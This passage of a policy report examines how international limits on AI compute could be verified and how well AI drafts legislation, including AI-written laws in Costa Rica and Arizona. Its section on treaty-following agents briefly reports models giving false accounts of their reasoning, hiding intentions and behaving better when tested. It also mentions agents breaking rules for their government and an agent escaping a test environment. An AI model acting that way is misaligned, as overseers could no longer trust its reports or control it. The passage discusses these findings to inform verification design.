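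This gap should shrink as old chips wear out or become outdated, because a state that could not secretly replace them would gradually lose its hidden capacity. But that would take years, and in the meantime better algorithms would let the state do more with the chips it had. An agreement would be most vulnerable soon after it began, when the parties had to rely on each other's declarations of the chips they already owned.

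Inspectors at a declared site would count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure none left. This would require permission to enter but no new technology. Between visits, chips could report their location. A server with a known position sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method depends on keeping the key secret, since anyone who extracted it could reply from somewhere else.

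Governments could try much of this verification before they sign any treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing it through export controls. Officials could check whether a buyer's stated use for its chips fits its line of business, which is inexpensive and unintrusive. They could also audit how much computing power a cloud provider gives each customer. The American rule of November 2026 on data centres that serve Chinese companies gives officials a reason to start, because they can't enforce it without knowing who the customers are.

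### Checking what the chips do

The owner of a declared site can use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting to prove that the site did nothing forbidden. The owner keeps a record of every job the chips performed, a verifier checks it, and together they work out whether enough chip-hours are missing to hide a violation.

Verification gets harder as sites grow. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP occupies 320 chips for 90 days. At a site with 10,000 chips, that is 3.2 per cent of capacity, so the owner has to account for about 97 per cent of the chips' time to rule out such a run. At Abilene, it is 0.03 per cent. Chips break down, sit idle and run below full speed, and at a site that large these ordinary losses could easily exceed the computing used by a hidden run. A low threshold is therefore hard to verify at the largest declared sites as well as the smallest hidden ones.

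A verifier can check that the records are true by repeating some of the training. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the snapshot. The verifier later picks a segment of the training at random, loads the snapshot from the start of that segment, runs the declared code on the declared data and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot. If it doesn't, the record is false or incomplete.

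Suppose a site used 3.2 per cent of its capacity for a forbidden run and recorded that time as something else. If re-running a false segment always exposes it, a verifier who re-ran about 90 random segments would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. At Abilene, where 0.03 per cent of the records would be false, the verifier would have to re-run about 9,500 segments for the same chance.

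A re-run can miss false records, because someone may design code and data to pass the test. Identical calculations can also give slightly different results on different machines, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance. Both sides must also agree on where to do the re-run. A developer won't send its weights to a computer that its rival controls, and the rival won't believe results from the developer's own machines. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted cluster "a tall order".

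A verifier could instead classify computing jobs by their power use and network traffic, without seeing any code. Ansari reports that programs doing this have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Those tests used cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against an owner trying to fool them.

Inspectors could restrict large training runs without knowing what each chip is doing by limiting the network connections between groups of chips. When chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, one full set of corrections takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while an answer of 1,000 words takes a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones to the outside. The group could still serve customers but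 would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment and physical access to the site.

Network limits are also becoming less effective as researchers find ways to train models with less communication. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, but a limit that works now may need tightening within a few years.

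Inspectors could also keep evidence of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust. A verifier could later use the evidence to check the owner's records, but only for clusters that have been declared.

On-chip attestation would build the compliance check into the chip. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. When the chip starts up, it checks that its software carries an approved signature, then uses the key to sign a report of what it is running. A verifier can confirm that signature from anywhere. Companies already sell a version of this. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) lists a Microsoft service that keeps customers' data hidden from the cloud provider, and similar efforts at OpenAI and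 Anthropic.

Those services protect a customer from a cloud company that has a reputation to lose. A treaty would need chips that a government could not tamper with, even if it owned them and had good laboratories. China would also have to believe that American chips contained no hidden functions, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei's. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop suitable mechanisms, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. If work began now, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

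A separate secure device attached to existing chips could be quicker to develop. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that developers could design and test one version in less than two years. Until something like it exists, a verifier who wants strong evidence needs people on site with wide access, which governments will be less willing to accept than a signed message from a chip.

### Witnesses and spies

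Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they can expose hidden sites as well as false records. Baker and colleagues consider them among the methods closest to being ready for use. The US securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards and extend the asylum offered in MIRI's draft to informants' families.

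The value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. A site with 32,000 chips needs builders, electricians and suppliers as well as researchers, while a few dozen trusted people might run one with 320. As AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people will witness it. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that agents that obey only their own government would also be less likely than people to report a violation.

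Intelligence agencies can look for secret projects without anyone's permission. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to watch the other by its own technical means and forbade interference. But an agency may refuse to show its evidence for fear of exposing its sources, and other countries then have to take its word.

Several weak methods can add up to a fairly strong one. If three methods each have a 20 per cent chance of catching a violation, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

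1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 per cent

In the worked example of two states with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, about a 40 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. Real verification methods don't fail independently, since a government that can hide a building can probably also keep watch on its staff. Still, a state that cheats has to defeat every method at once, and it may not know how good its rival's spies are. Baker and colleagues therefore want six layers of verification, although they expect the technical ones to remain beatable until researchers make much more progress.

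### Limits on research

An agreement that limits only compute grows weaker as algorithms improve, so MIRI's draft also restricts research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how compliance with such restrictions could be checked. Research leaves far fewer physical traces than training. Scher cites an analysis of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of the models' new techniques with fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

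MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so a researcher could develop many forbidden techniques on a cluster half that size without declaring it. Lowering the limit would bring university departments and small companies under international inspection.

The task is easier than this suggests, partly because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers have to test them at scale before relying on them. Few people can advance the frontier, as MIRI's draft also assumes, and Scher expects most of them would stop if the work became a crime. He guesses total effort would fall to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative, and it depends on whether researchers expect states to enforce the ban.

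Scher lists 28 possible methods. For companies that declare themselves, he favours automatic ones, such as an AI system that reads all the company's code and reports only whether it contains forbidden research. This would protect trade secrets better than a human reader would, because inspectors would not see the rest of the code. But inspectors would need proof that the system had read everything and that nobody had tricked it. Companies could also register research plans in advance, or have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden work was going on. Such statements would take little effort and would not stop a determined cheat, but they would give each signatory a personal reason to ask questions.

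He relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence to find secret projects. Another of his methods could detect forbidden research when someone tries to use the results. A group with a small hidden cluster might find a better training method but need a large data centre to exploit it. If inspectors review the code of every big training run at the monitored sites, they can ask where an unfamiliar technique came from. This seems the most promising idea on the list because inspectors would have few sites to watch. It would not catch a group with enough hidden chips to do its own training.

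AI systems that do research could make verification much harder. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but few human experts who might reveal it. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. However, monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people, and inspectors could screen models' work at declared sites for signs of forbidden research.

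The methods aimed at people are open to abuse. *Article IX* of MIRI's draft suggests tracking the employment and whereabouts of researchers who used to do restricted work. A government could easily use such a list against dissidents, or against scientists who wanted to emigrate. Scher acknowledges the danger of political repression and is unsure how well anyone could verify research limits. On his evidence, inspectors could probably stop large companies from doing forbidden research openly, but a state would have a good chance of keeping a small programme secret.

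### Monitoring and espionage

Better monitoring might not make an agreement easier to reach, because, Daley argues, the information that reassures one side often reveals something the other needs to keep secret. To judge whether a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The same data would show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work and how its best laboratory organises training.

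He compares this with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also be used for spying. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a scientific finding. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and other matters, and they never agreed on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

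Daley thinks AI could make this problem self-reinforcing. A state that fears spying gives its rival less data. The rival is then less certain that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI tools speed up this cycle because they can extract more secrets from the same data, including data a rival stored years earlier, and so could make governments less willing to accept any monitoring.

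Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates the answer about compliance from all other information and lets the inspected state check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. An ideal system would report only that no run at a site had exceeded the limit. Researchers have reduced leaks of this kind in six small test tasks, but Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state. He also wants joint technical tests to begin before governments harden their positions, because scientists spent two decades preparing the methods for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and that would be far too long for AI.

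The cycle is a real danger, but states have broken out of it before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. Both governments accepted this because they wanted the agreement and could restrict what the inspectors saw. Governments could also follow the 1963 model and begin by limiting only what they can check from a distance, such as runs that need tens of megawatts, leaving the rest until they trust each other or the technology more. With AI, however, whatever they left unrestricted would grow more dangerous every year.

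Daley starts with a more modest measure than a cap. In his example, the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, but could train whatever they liked. Each would gain some protection against surprise. A state that expected a small lead to become permanent would still refuse, because it would be warning its rival and getting nothing in return.

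### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes to reduce the need for inspectors by building compliance into the AI agents that governments use. Before acting, such an agent would look for parts of the treaty that its task might breach. It would consider how a lawyer could interpret them, consult the rulings of any tribunal the parties had set up, and estimate how likely the action was to violate the treaty. If the risk was above a level fixed in advance, the agent would refuse and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative. To save time, it might run the full check only when a case looked doubtful.

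Current models seem to know enough law for the idea to be plausible. When researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a 2025 international law competition for students, the judges gave them average to superior marks, including a few that were nearly perfect. The judges found the legal analysis weaker than the writing.

It would be harder for China, say, to verify that American agents had followed the treaty. Reading the agents' written reasoning would not be enough, because a model's account of how it reached a conclusion may be false. In one experiment, models correctly described how a lawyer should identify a rule of customary international law. But when the researchers pressed them on how they had found their own answers, it turned out that they had done a general literature search that included unsuitable sources. Other studies found that training models not to express bad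 intentions in their reasoning can teach them to hide those intentions. Some models also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested.

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the parties could test the agents together until both were satisfied with the agents' behavior, regardless of their internal workings. This is practical, but it covers only the copy they tested. China would also need to know that the United States was still using the same weights and instructions in its government departments and military bases. On-chip attestation is the obvious way to prove this, but it is not yet strong enough. The United States could also give the forbidden work to people, or to another agent on chips that China didn't know about.

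Treaty-following agents would therefore depend on the same chip inventories and attestation that a compute limit needs. These agents could still prevent violations that no leader had ordered, such as when an agent breaks the rules to benefit its government. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably build such agents from 2024 systems with a few years of work. For much more capable systems, they expected this to be about as hard as aligning AI in general.

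## How well AI drafts legislation

Every limit on AI, from a compute threshold to an inspector's right of entry, has to be written as legal text. Legislative drafters turn a policy decision into text that sets out who must do what and what happens if they do not, and a legislature or agency enacts it. Language models handle the language part of this work well. The rest involves choosing what the law should do, and a drafter who makes those choices alone is making policy.

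### What a drafter does

Suppose a legislature wants developers to report any AI agent that breaks out of a test environment. The drafter has to settle at least these questions.

| Task | A question it raises here | Language or value? |
|---|---|---|
| Settling the policy | Must developers report an escape that hurt nobody? | Value |
| Defining terms | Has an agent "escaped" if it only read a file on an outside server? | Value, then language |
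| Stating duties and exceptions | How many hours does the developer have, and are military projects exempt? | Value, then language |
| Fitting the text to existing law | Does another statute already use the word "incident" differently? | Mostly language |
| Setting sanctions | Is the fine $1 million or 3 per cent of turnover? | Value |
| Setting the start date | Do companies get a year to prepare? | Value |

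A definition that looks like a technical detail can decide whether a law covers an event. California's definition of a critical safety incident, for example, left out the escape of OpenAI's agents.

Manfred Kohler, who has spent most of his career drafting EU product law, gives another example in the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's *The Loophole* (2025). EU law allows businesses to sell only "safe products". He lists dozens of questions that this leaves open, and skill with words can't answer them. For example, is a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm acceptable, and is that per use or per year? Does a laser hair remover have to be safe for a child who plays with it as a toy gun?

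Good drafters therefore ask questions before they write. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes how Ward Hussey, the main tax drafter in the US House of Representatives for much of the post-war period, grilled congressional staff about their choices and the alternatives before he wrote anything. Britain's chief drafter told Brecknell (2026) that she helps ministers "get to the bottom of what they want to change". If someone simply asks a chatbot for a bill, it will usually write one and guess at any details the request leaves out.

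A British government tool finds duties to report or consult that are scattered through the statute book, but Hermer (2026) told Parliament in *Government Departments* that the tool does not indicate whether those duties are useful.

### Announcements and actual use

In November 2023, an ordinance about replacing water meters became law in Porto Alegre, Brazil. According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026), councillor Ramiro Rosário had typed a 49-word prompt into ChatGPT and got back a full draft with justifications within seconds. The 35-member council did not know this when it voted, and Rosário said later that his colleagues would never have put the proposal to a vote if he had told them. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* describes the ordinance as the first enacted law known to be AI-written and notes that it passed unanimously. The unanimous vote is weak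 evidence of good drafting, because the councillors were presumably voting on the idea rather than the wording.

In April 2025 Dubai's ruler said that the United Arab Emirates' new Regulatory Intelligence Office would use AI to suggest changes to the law and speed up legislation by as much as 70 per cent. That figure was a forecast, and there is still little public evidence of what the office has produced. Schneier on Security points out that drafting is rarely what holds up a law, so faster drafting may not speed up legislation much. If drafting took a tenth of the time between an idea and its enactment, for example, instant drafting would save only 10 per cent of that time.

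IE University's *AI to draft legislation?* reports that Albania's government uses AI to align national law with EU law, which the country must do to join the EU. This project suits the technology better because the EU has already made most of the policy choices. Ohio has used AI since 2020 to revise its administrative code, and Jon Husted, then its lieutenant governor, credited the project with removing 2.2 million words. That figure doesn't show whether the remaining rules are better.

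American federal agencies also want to use AI to write new rules. ProPublica, citing department records and six staff members, reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Officials thought AI could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work (Ascher 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* quotes the department's top lawyer as wanting rules that are "good enough", although the department is responsible for travellers' safety. The Treasury has reported a tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). These reports describe plans and tools rather than finished rules. Philip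 Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute warned that a judge can strike down a rule if the agency skips the required steps (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*).

Claims about who uses AI drafting software deserve some suspicion. In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue reported, citing the start-up Vulcan Technologies, that the US Department of Education used the company's drafting software. Vulcan's chief executive later denied this in a comment under the article.

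Individual legislators have adopted AI more informally. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) cites a survey in which 44 per cent of state legislative staff used AI at work in 2025, up from 20 per cent in 2024, though that includes research and summaries as well as drafting. Kent Roe, a member of South Dakota's legislature, which has only about 60 staff, runs first drafts of his bills through the chatbot Grok and asks for a "constitutional stress test". He sometimes repeats a prompt ten or even a hundred times to find the right answer, which should filter out random errors but not mistakes the model makes every time. In Washington, House Republicans have built a "Byrd Bot" to generate text that complies with the Senate's budget rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026).

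Professional drafting offices are more cautious. British officials most commonly use AI to check and critique drafts (McNeill, *Scotland Office*, 2026), and the Cabinet Office says a lead human drafter remains responsible for the result. Australia's federal drafters are still trialling the technology (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, 2026). New Zealand's office tested AI on one narrow job, writing the first draft of the explanatory notes that accompany amendment bills (Apolitical, *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain language summaries*).

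The clearest success has also come from checking legislation for errors. Stokel-Walker reports that an AI error-finder built by a member of the Estonian public exposed a mistake that human drafters had made and parliament had missed. The mistake let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month.

### What the House's lawyers see

The Office of the Legislative Counsel drafts and checks bills for members of the US House. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarises interviews by Politico with eight current and former officials who have worked in or with the office. Congressional staff and outside groups now send it bills they wrote with Claude or ChatGPT. One person who had advised the office said its lawyers take longer to fix these drafts than they would to write the bills themselves.

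The errors are small but can be expensive. Wade Ballou, who ran the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A $1,000 credit takes $1,000 off a tax bill, while a $1,000 deduction saves someone taxed at 22 per cent only $220. A grant can reach people who owe no tax. Definitions cause similar trouble. A bill that defines "state" as the 50 states can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a programme. AI drafts also cite the wrong sections of existing statutes.

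The first two kinds of error are worse than the third because the sentence reads well, and only someone who knows the intended policy will notice the mistake. Software can catch many wrong citations. The office already has a tool that shows how a bill would change existing law, and it returns an error if it cannot confidently place a change.

Press reports often cite these complaints alongside a 72 per cent rise in requests to the office. That figure comes from *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025) and covers only the first 60 days of a two-year Congress. Burke's later testimony, which The Next Web reports, covers thirteen months. The last row of the table shows the difference between the two, assuming the office counted requests the same way both times.

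| Requests to the office | Congress starting January 2023 | Congress starting January 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| First 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |
| Remainder of the 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −5.8% |

After the surge of the first two months, demand was slightly lower than two years earlier, and Burke did not attribute the surge to AI. The number of bills introduced had also been rising for years, from 6,536 in the 2015–16 Congress to 9,709 in the 2021–22 Congress, which ended weeks after ChatGPT came out. The 72 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence of a large increase in bills drafted with AI.

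The office is still under strain. It had 78 attorneys for 23,239 requests in thirteen months, or about 300 each, and 58 per cent of the attorneys had less than ten years' service. Burke describes a "training bottleneck", in which the experts in each field of law must also teach the newcomers. Repairing a bad draft leaves them less time for both their other legal work and their teaching. To save time, the office has introduced a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and want no legal review. A member could use it for an AI draft whose substance no lawyer has reviewed.

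The claim that fixing an AI draft takes longer than writing from scratch rests on interviews, some of them anonymous, and nobody appears to have timed the work. Lawyers may also remember the worst drafts best. Burke wrote in March 2026 that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", but also that text from outsiders often takes much longer to review, whether a person or a computer produced it. An AI draft might therefore take longer to fix than writing from scratch and still be no worse than what a lobbyist would have sent. Most of the evidence concerns staff with little drafting experience using general chatbots. The office's own lawyers could not use commercial AI, according to a designer of its comparison tool, though a group of them is now evaluating Microsoft Copilot. No bill that either chamber has voted on is known to be entirely AI-written.

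### Tests of drafting quality

Controlled tests could settle some of this, but very few exist. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which experienced drafters and a 2026 model wrote a bill from the same instructions and other drafters marked the results blind. In an early trial of ChatGPT, described in *Legislation for AI Legislation with AI*, Hill found it "Not up to the task yet", but that was in 2023.

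The most useful test comes from Roy Lee, a legislative drafter in Guernsey, writing in the same issue of *The Loophole* as Kohler. Lee first asked a model to draft a law banning XL Bully dogs and found no obvious errors. But it bothered him that he could check only what the model had written and had no way of seeing what it had left out. So he instead asked twelve models which policy questions he would need to settle before drafting a law on citizens' assemblies, prompted each a second time for anything it had missed, and merged the answers.

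The twelve models together found 71 topics that might merit a provision. The best, Claude Sonnet 3.5, found 42, or 59 per cent, and the worst found 25. These shares are probably too high, because the total leaves out any topic that all the models missed. Lee still had a usable checklist after about two days. A similar list for a postal law had taken him six weeks some fifteen years earlier, though the comparison is rough, since the subjects differed and he scored the answers himself. He got similar results with a sales tax, and recommends using several models together. The models he tested all date from 2024, and current ones would very likely find more topics.

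AI has also been tested on tasks related to drafting. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, used six models to summarise about 1,000 bills over two years, and fewer than 3 per cent of the summaries met its standards. That is surprisingly low, because summarising a bill looks easier than drafting one. But some of the models must have been old by the end, and the figure is hard to interpret because the service did not report how often its analysts' first drafts pass.

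AI does much better at drafting contracts. LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced reliable work 73.3 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for the best human lawyer. That is 22 of 30 tasks against 21, which is close enough to call a tie and impressive for a model that is now more than a year old. But this result may not carry over to statutes, which have to work in situations nobody discussed, for people who never agreed to them and can't renegotiate them.

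*Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested AI on the narrow task of formatting legal citations and measured 60 per cent accuracy for printed federal statutes and 39 per cent for administrative law. A drafting office could fix most of these errors with ordinary software.

In the newest experiment, *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), six families of models drafted 40 constitutions from scratch for an imaginary community of AI agents, with one model playing all the delegates in each session. The 627 clauses made legal sense, and the drafts shared basics such as fair procedure, but the rest of the content depended on the model. One family devoted half its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, while another devoted only 12 per cent. A legislator who asks a chatbot for a first draft therefore gets priorities that depend on which chatbot they choose.

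### The argument for more detailed law

Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, expect AI to shift power towards legislatures. Legislators who are short of staff often turn to lobbyists, who supply expertise and draft text free of charge. Sanders and Schneier describe a study which found that the state legislatures with the fewest resources copied the most text from elsewhere. Congress is short of staff too. Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that committee staffs are about 40 per cent smaller than in 1980.

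Legislators also leave detail to agencies, which became riskier in the United States in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress now has more reason to spell out the results it wants. An AI system can draft equally well on crop machinery and street lighting, keep track of thousands of pages, and detect that a list of disasters repeated throughout an insurance bill omits one on its ninth appearance. In 2015 a similar slip, four badly chosen words, nearly brought down the Affordable Care Act, which would have put health cover for more than 7 million Americans at risk.

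AI can help legislators deal with lobbyists even if it drafts nothing. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, told The Economist that she uses it to check lobbyists' claims during hearings and has caught some of them lying.

A commenter on Schneier's blog raised a good objection to detailed AI-drafted laws. If AI only applies the legislator's general principle to many cases, the principle alone would have been enough, and if it applies the principle badly, the law will contain many errors. Kohler's example of safe products addresses the first half of the objection, because a general principle leaves real questions open and people face years of uncertainty while courts settle them. But someone must still answer those questions. A legislator who spent five minutes on each of 600 small choices in a bill would need 50 hours. If she does not spend that time, the model makes the choices, and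 discretion moves from agency officials, whose decisions courts can review, to whoever wrote the prompt. Detail also gives lobbyists more places to hide exceptions. Schneier on Security borrows the term "microlegislation" for loopholes that readers cannot see until they take effect.

A drafting system could help a legislature revise compute thresholds for frontier AI more often as they become outdated, but each revision would still need enough votes to pass.

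### Conformity, false confidence and accountability

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that models trained on existing law may make new law resemble it. Ricaud and Galushko's experiment gives him some support. Most of the clauses the models wrote combined familiar human rights with technical vocabulary, and those about agents that modify themselves described self-modification as a kind of learning, without specifying what would be different. Human drafters mostly borrow too, and this often helps in ordinary legislation because courts already know what the standard phrases mean. Borrowing does more harm when the subject is new and the old categories fit it badly.

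False confidence seems the more serious problem. Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania worries that legislators will trust AI drafts because the text is polished and arrives in seconds. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) shows how this can happen. When GPT-4o marked other models' answers to a Polish legal exam, it roughly agreed with the human examiners about style but gave far higher marks than they did for the use of legal provisions and the logic of the argument. A busy legislator without legal training may well make the same mistake. Priestley adds that chatbots tend to agree with a user who is already building a case.

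Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer, objects in McQue's article that nobody can hold an AI to account for its errors, because it cannot explain why it chose its words. The usual reply is that the politician is accountable, as they would be for an intern's draft. According to Smith (2026), in *Legislative Drafting*, the member who presents a bill in the House of Commons takes responsibility for it. But officials there keep no record of when they use Copilot, so if a bad clause passes, it may be impossible to find out where it came from. Rosário's colleagues in Porto Alegre did not know he had used AI, so they could not have asked him about its risks.

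Legal theory offers little protection against legislatures that adopt AI drafts carelessly. Many philosophers of law hold that a legal text expresses the intention of an author with authority, and a chatbot arguably has no intentions. Rabanos and Spaić conclude that a text written without any intention can still be law, which courts interpret and apply. On that view, if a legislature enacts a chatbot's mistake, people have to obey it until a court or another statute corrects it.

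## Whether AI can be trusted to draft rules for AI

When ChatGPT drafted Porto Alegre's ordinance on water meters, its maker, OpenAI, had nothing to gain from the wording. But a company whose system drafts a law on AI has a stake in the wording, because it has to obey that law. How much this conflict of interest matters depends on what people let the AI do. The table separates four proposals that leave humans with very different amounts of control.

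| Proposal | Who decides whether the text takes effect | Nearest real case |
|---|---|---|
| AI supplies text that a legislature adopts | Elected legislators | Arizona's definition of a deepfake |
| AI proposes treaty language | Governments, usually with their parliaments | Trial drafts by academics |
| AI helps write the document its maker trains it on | The company | Anthropic's constitution for Claude |
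| AI updates binding rules without a new vote | Nobody, at the time of the change | None known |

### Costa Rica's bill

In May 2023, Vanessa Castro and four other members of Costa Rica's Legislative Assembly introduced an AI regulation bill that ChatGPT had written. *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica* (Castro Mora, 2023) reproduces the prompt, which instructed the chatbot to think like a lawyer and legislative adviser, take account of the constitution and ask about anything it was unsure of. The sponsors left ChatGPT's text unaltered, including most of the introduction. They wanted to start a debate and expected a committee to improve the bill.

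The Costa Rican bill drafted by ChatGPT needed improving. Its Article 14 lists subjects that the country's telecommunications law might cover, but doesn't amend that law or impose any duties. Article 13 calls for proportionate penalties but sets none. In Context's *ChatGPT drafts law as Latin America seeks to regulate AI*, Congresswoman Johana Obando called the bill a "list of good wishes" and said ChatGPT had made up statistics and articles of the constitution. The bill does claim, without a source, that 85 per cent of AI projects run into obstacles because of biased or unexplainable algorithms. It also attributes the principle of human dignity to Article 1 of the constitution, but that article declares Costa Rica a democratic, free and independent republic.

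The bill's definition of "algorithmic responsibility" could have helped AI companies. It attributes responsibility to AI agents for the results of their decisions. The bill defines an AI agent as a computer system and defines developers separately, as people or companies. Taken literally, this makes the software responsible for the harm it does. Software owns nothing, so it is the extreme case of Shavell's judgment-proof defendant. A victim could win in court and collect nothing, because the developer would not have to pay.

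A court would probably not go that far, because another article requires those who develop and use AI to take responsibility for their actions. ChatGPT may just have garbled the common phrase "algorithmic accountability", which usually means that people must answer for what their algorithms do. But the mistake happens to favour companies like the one that made ChatGPT.

The science and technology committee approved a replacement text in September 2024. Its report, the Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica* (2024), keeps the definition word for word and repeats the mistake about Article 1. The committee had consulted ministries, universities and business groups, and the report summarises eight replies without mentioning the definition in any of the summaries. The economy ministry complained that the bill was general and imprecise,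 and a national bank had no comments.

Under the new text, existing law would govern claims for damages, according to the Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica's *Pronunciamiento sobre el proyecto de ley Expediente N.° 23.771* (2025), so the definition might have little effect in practice. The bill has been on the full Assembly's agenda since October 2024, and the OECD's *Law on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Costa Rica* (2026) still described it as a bill in May 2026.

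### Arizona's definition

Alexander Kolodin, a Republican in Arizona's House of Representatives, gave ChatGPT a much smaller job. He was writing a bill on deepfakes, and PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Used to Write Part of Arizona State Law on Deepfakes* (2024) quotes him as saying he was "by no means a computer scientist". He asked the chatbot to define a deepfake, and several lawyers then reviewed the language, according to KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* (2024). The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2394* records no votes against the bill in either chamber. Governor Katie Hobbs signed it in May 2024 without knowing that AI had written any of it.

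The Arizona State Legislature's *Digital impersonation of candidate or other person* covers a recording only if someone made it "using deep generative methods and artificial intelligence techniques". The law would not apply to a genuine video that a campaign slowed down with ordinary editing software to make a rival sound drunk. Kolodin may have wanted that limit, since his subject was AI. The definition has four other conditions, one of which excludes parody and satire. Kolodin asked ChatGPT for help with the technical part, so it probably wrote the condition about AI techniques, but it is unclear how much of the rest it wrote.

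Coble (2024), in *Arizona's new deepfake law is well-Intentioned, but fatally flawed*, complains first that most victims will get no actual relief. In most cases a court can only declare the recording fake. Kolodin credited ChatGPT only with the definition, so people are probably to blame for this weakness.

Arizona is the better example for legislatures, because a person had already decided what the law should do and lawyers had only one definition to check. Even so, the governor should have been told that AI was used. *AI tools are being asked to draft laws* (Hersey, 2024) reports that Kolodin himself thinks legislators should be open about using AI.

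### Treaties and company documents

International lawyers have tried using chatbots to draft treaties, including one that would ban AI from nuclear command and control. A model can draw on more treaties than any expert has read, and the lawyers found some of its proposals inventive, but they were less impressed by its research. When they pressed ChatGPT on its statement that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles, it replied that it had no evidence. No government appears to have proposed an AI-written draft in negotiations on AI.

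Treaty drafting has a natural protection against bias. If an American negotiator arrived with text from an American model, Chinese lawyers would search it for anything that favoured the United States, perhaps with a Chinese model. But this check only catches bias that helps one side. If both countries' models made the same omission, or both produced text that was too generous to AI developers in general, neither side would have a reason to object. A government could also try to bias future models by publishing large amounts of text that supports its legal position, in the hope that developers train on it.

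The third proposal is already in use. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which describes how it wants them to behave. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic credits several Claude models with commenting on drafts and, in many cases, writing first-draft text, though its staff wrote most of the document. It is less clear how much, if at all, OpenAI's models helped write the equivalent document, the Model Spec.

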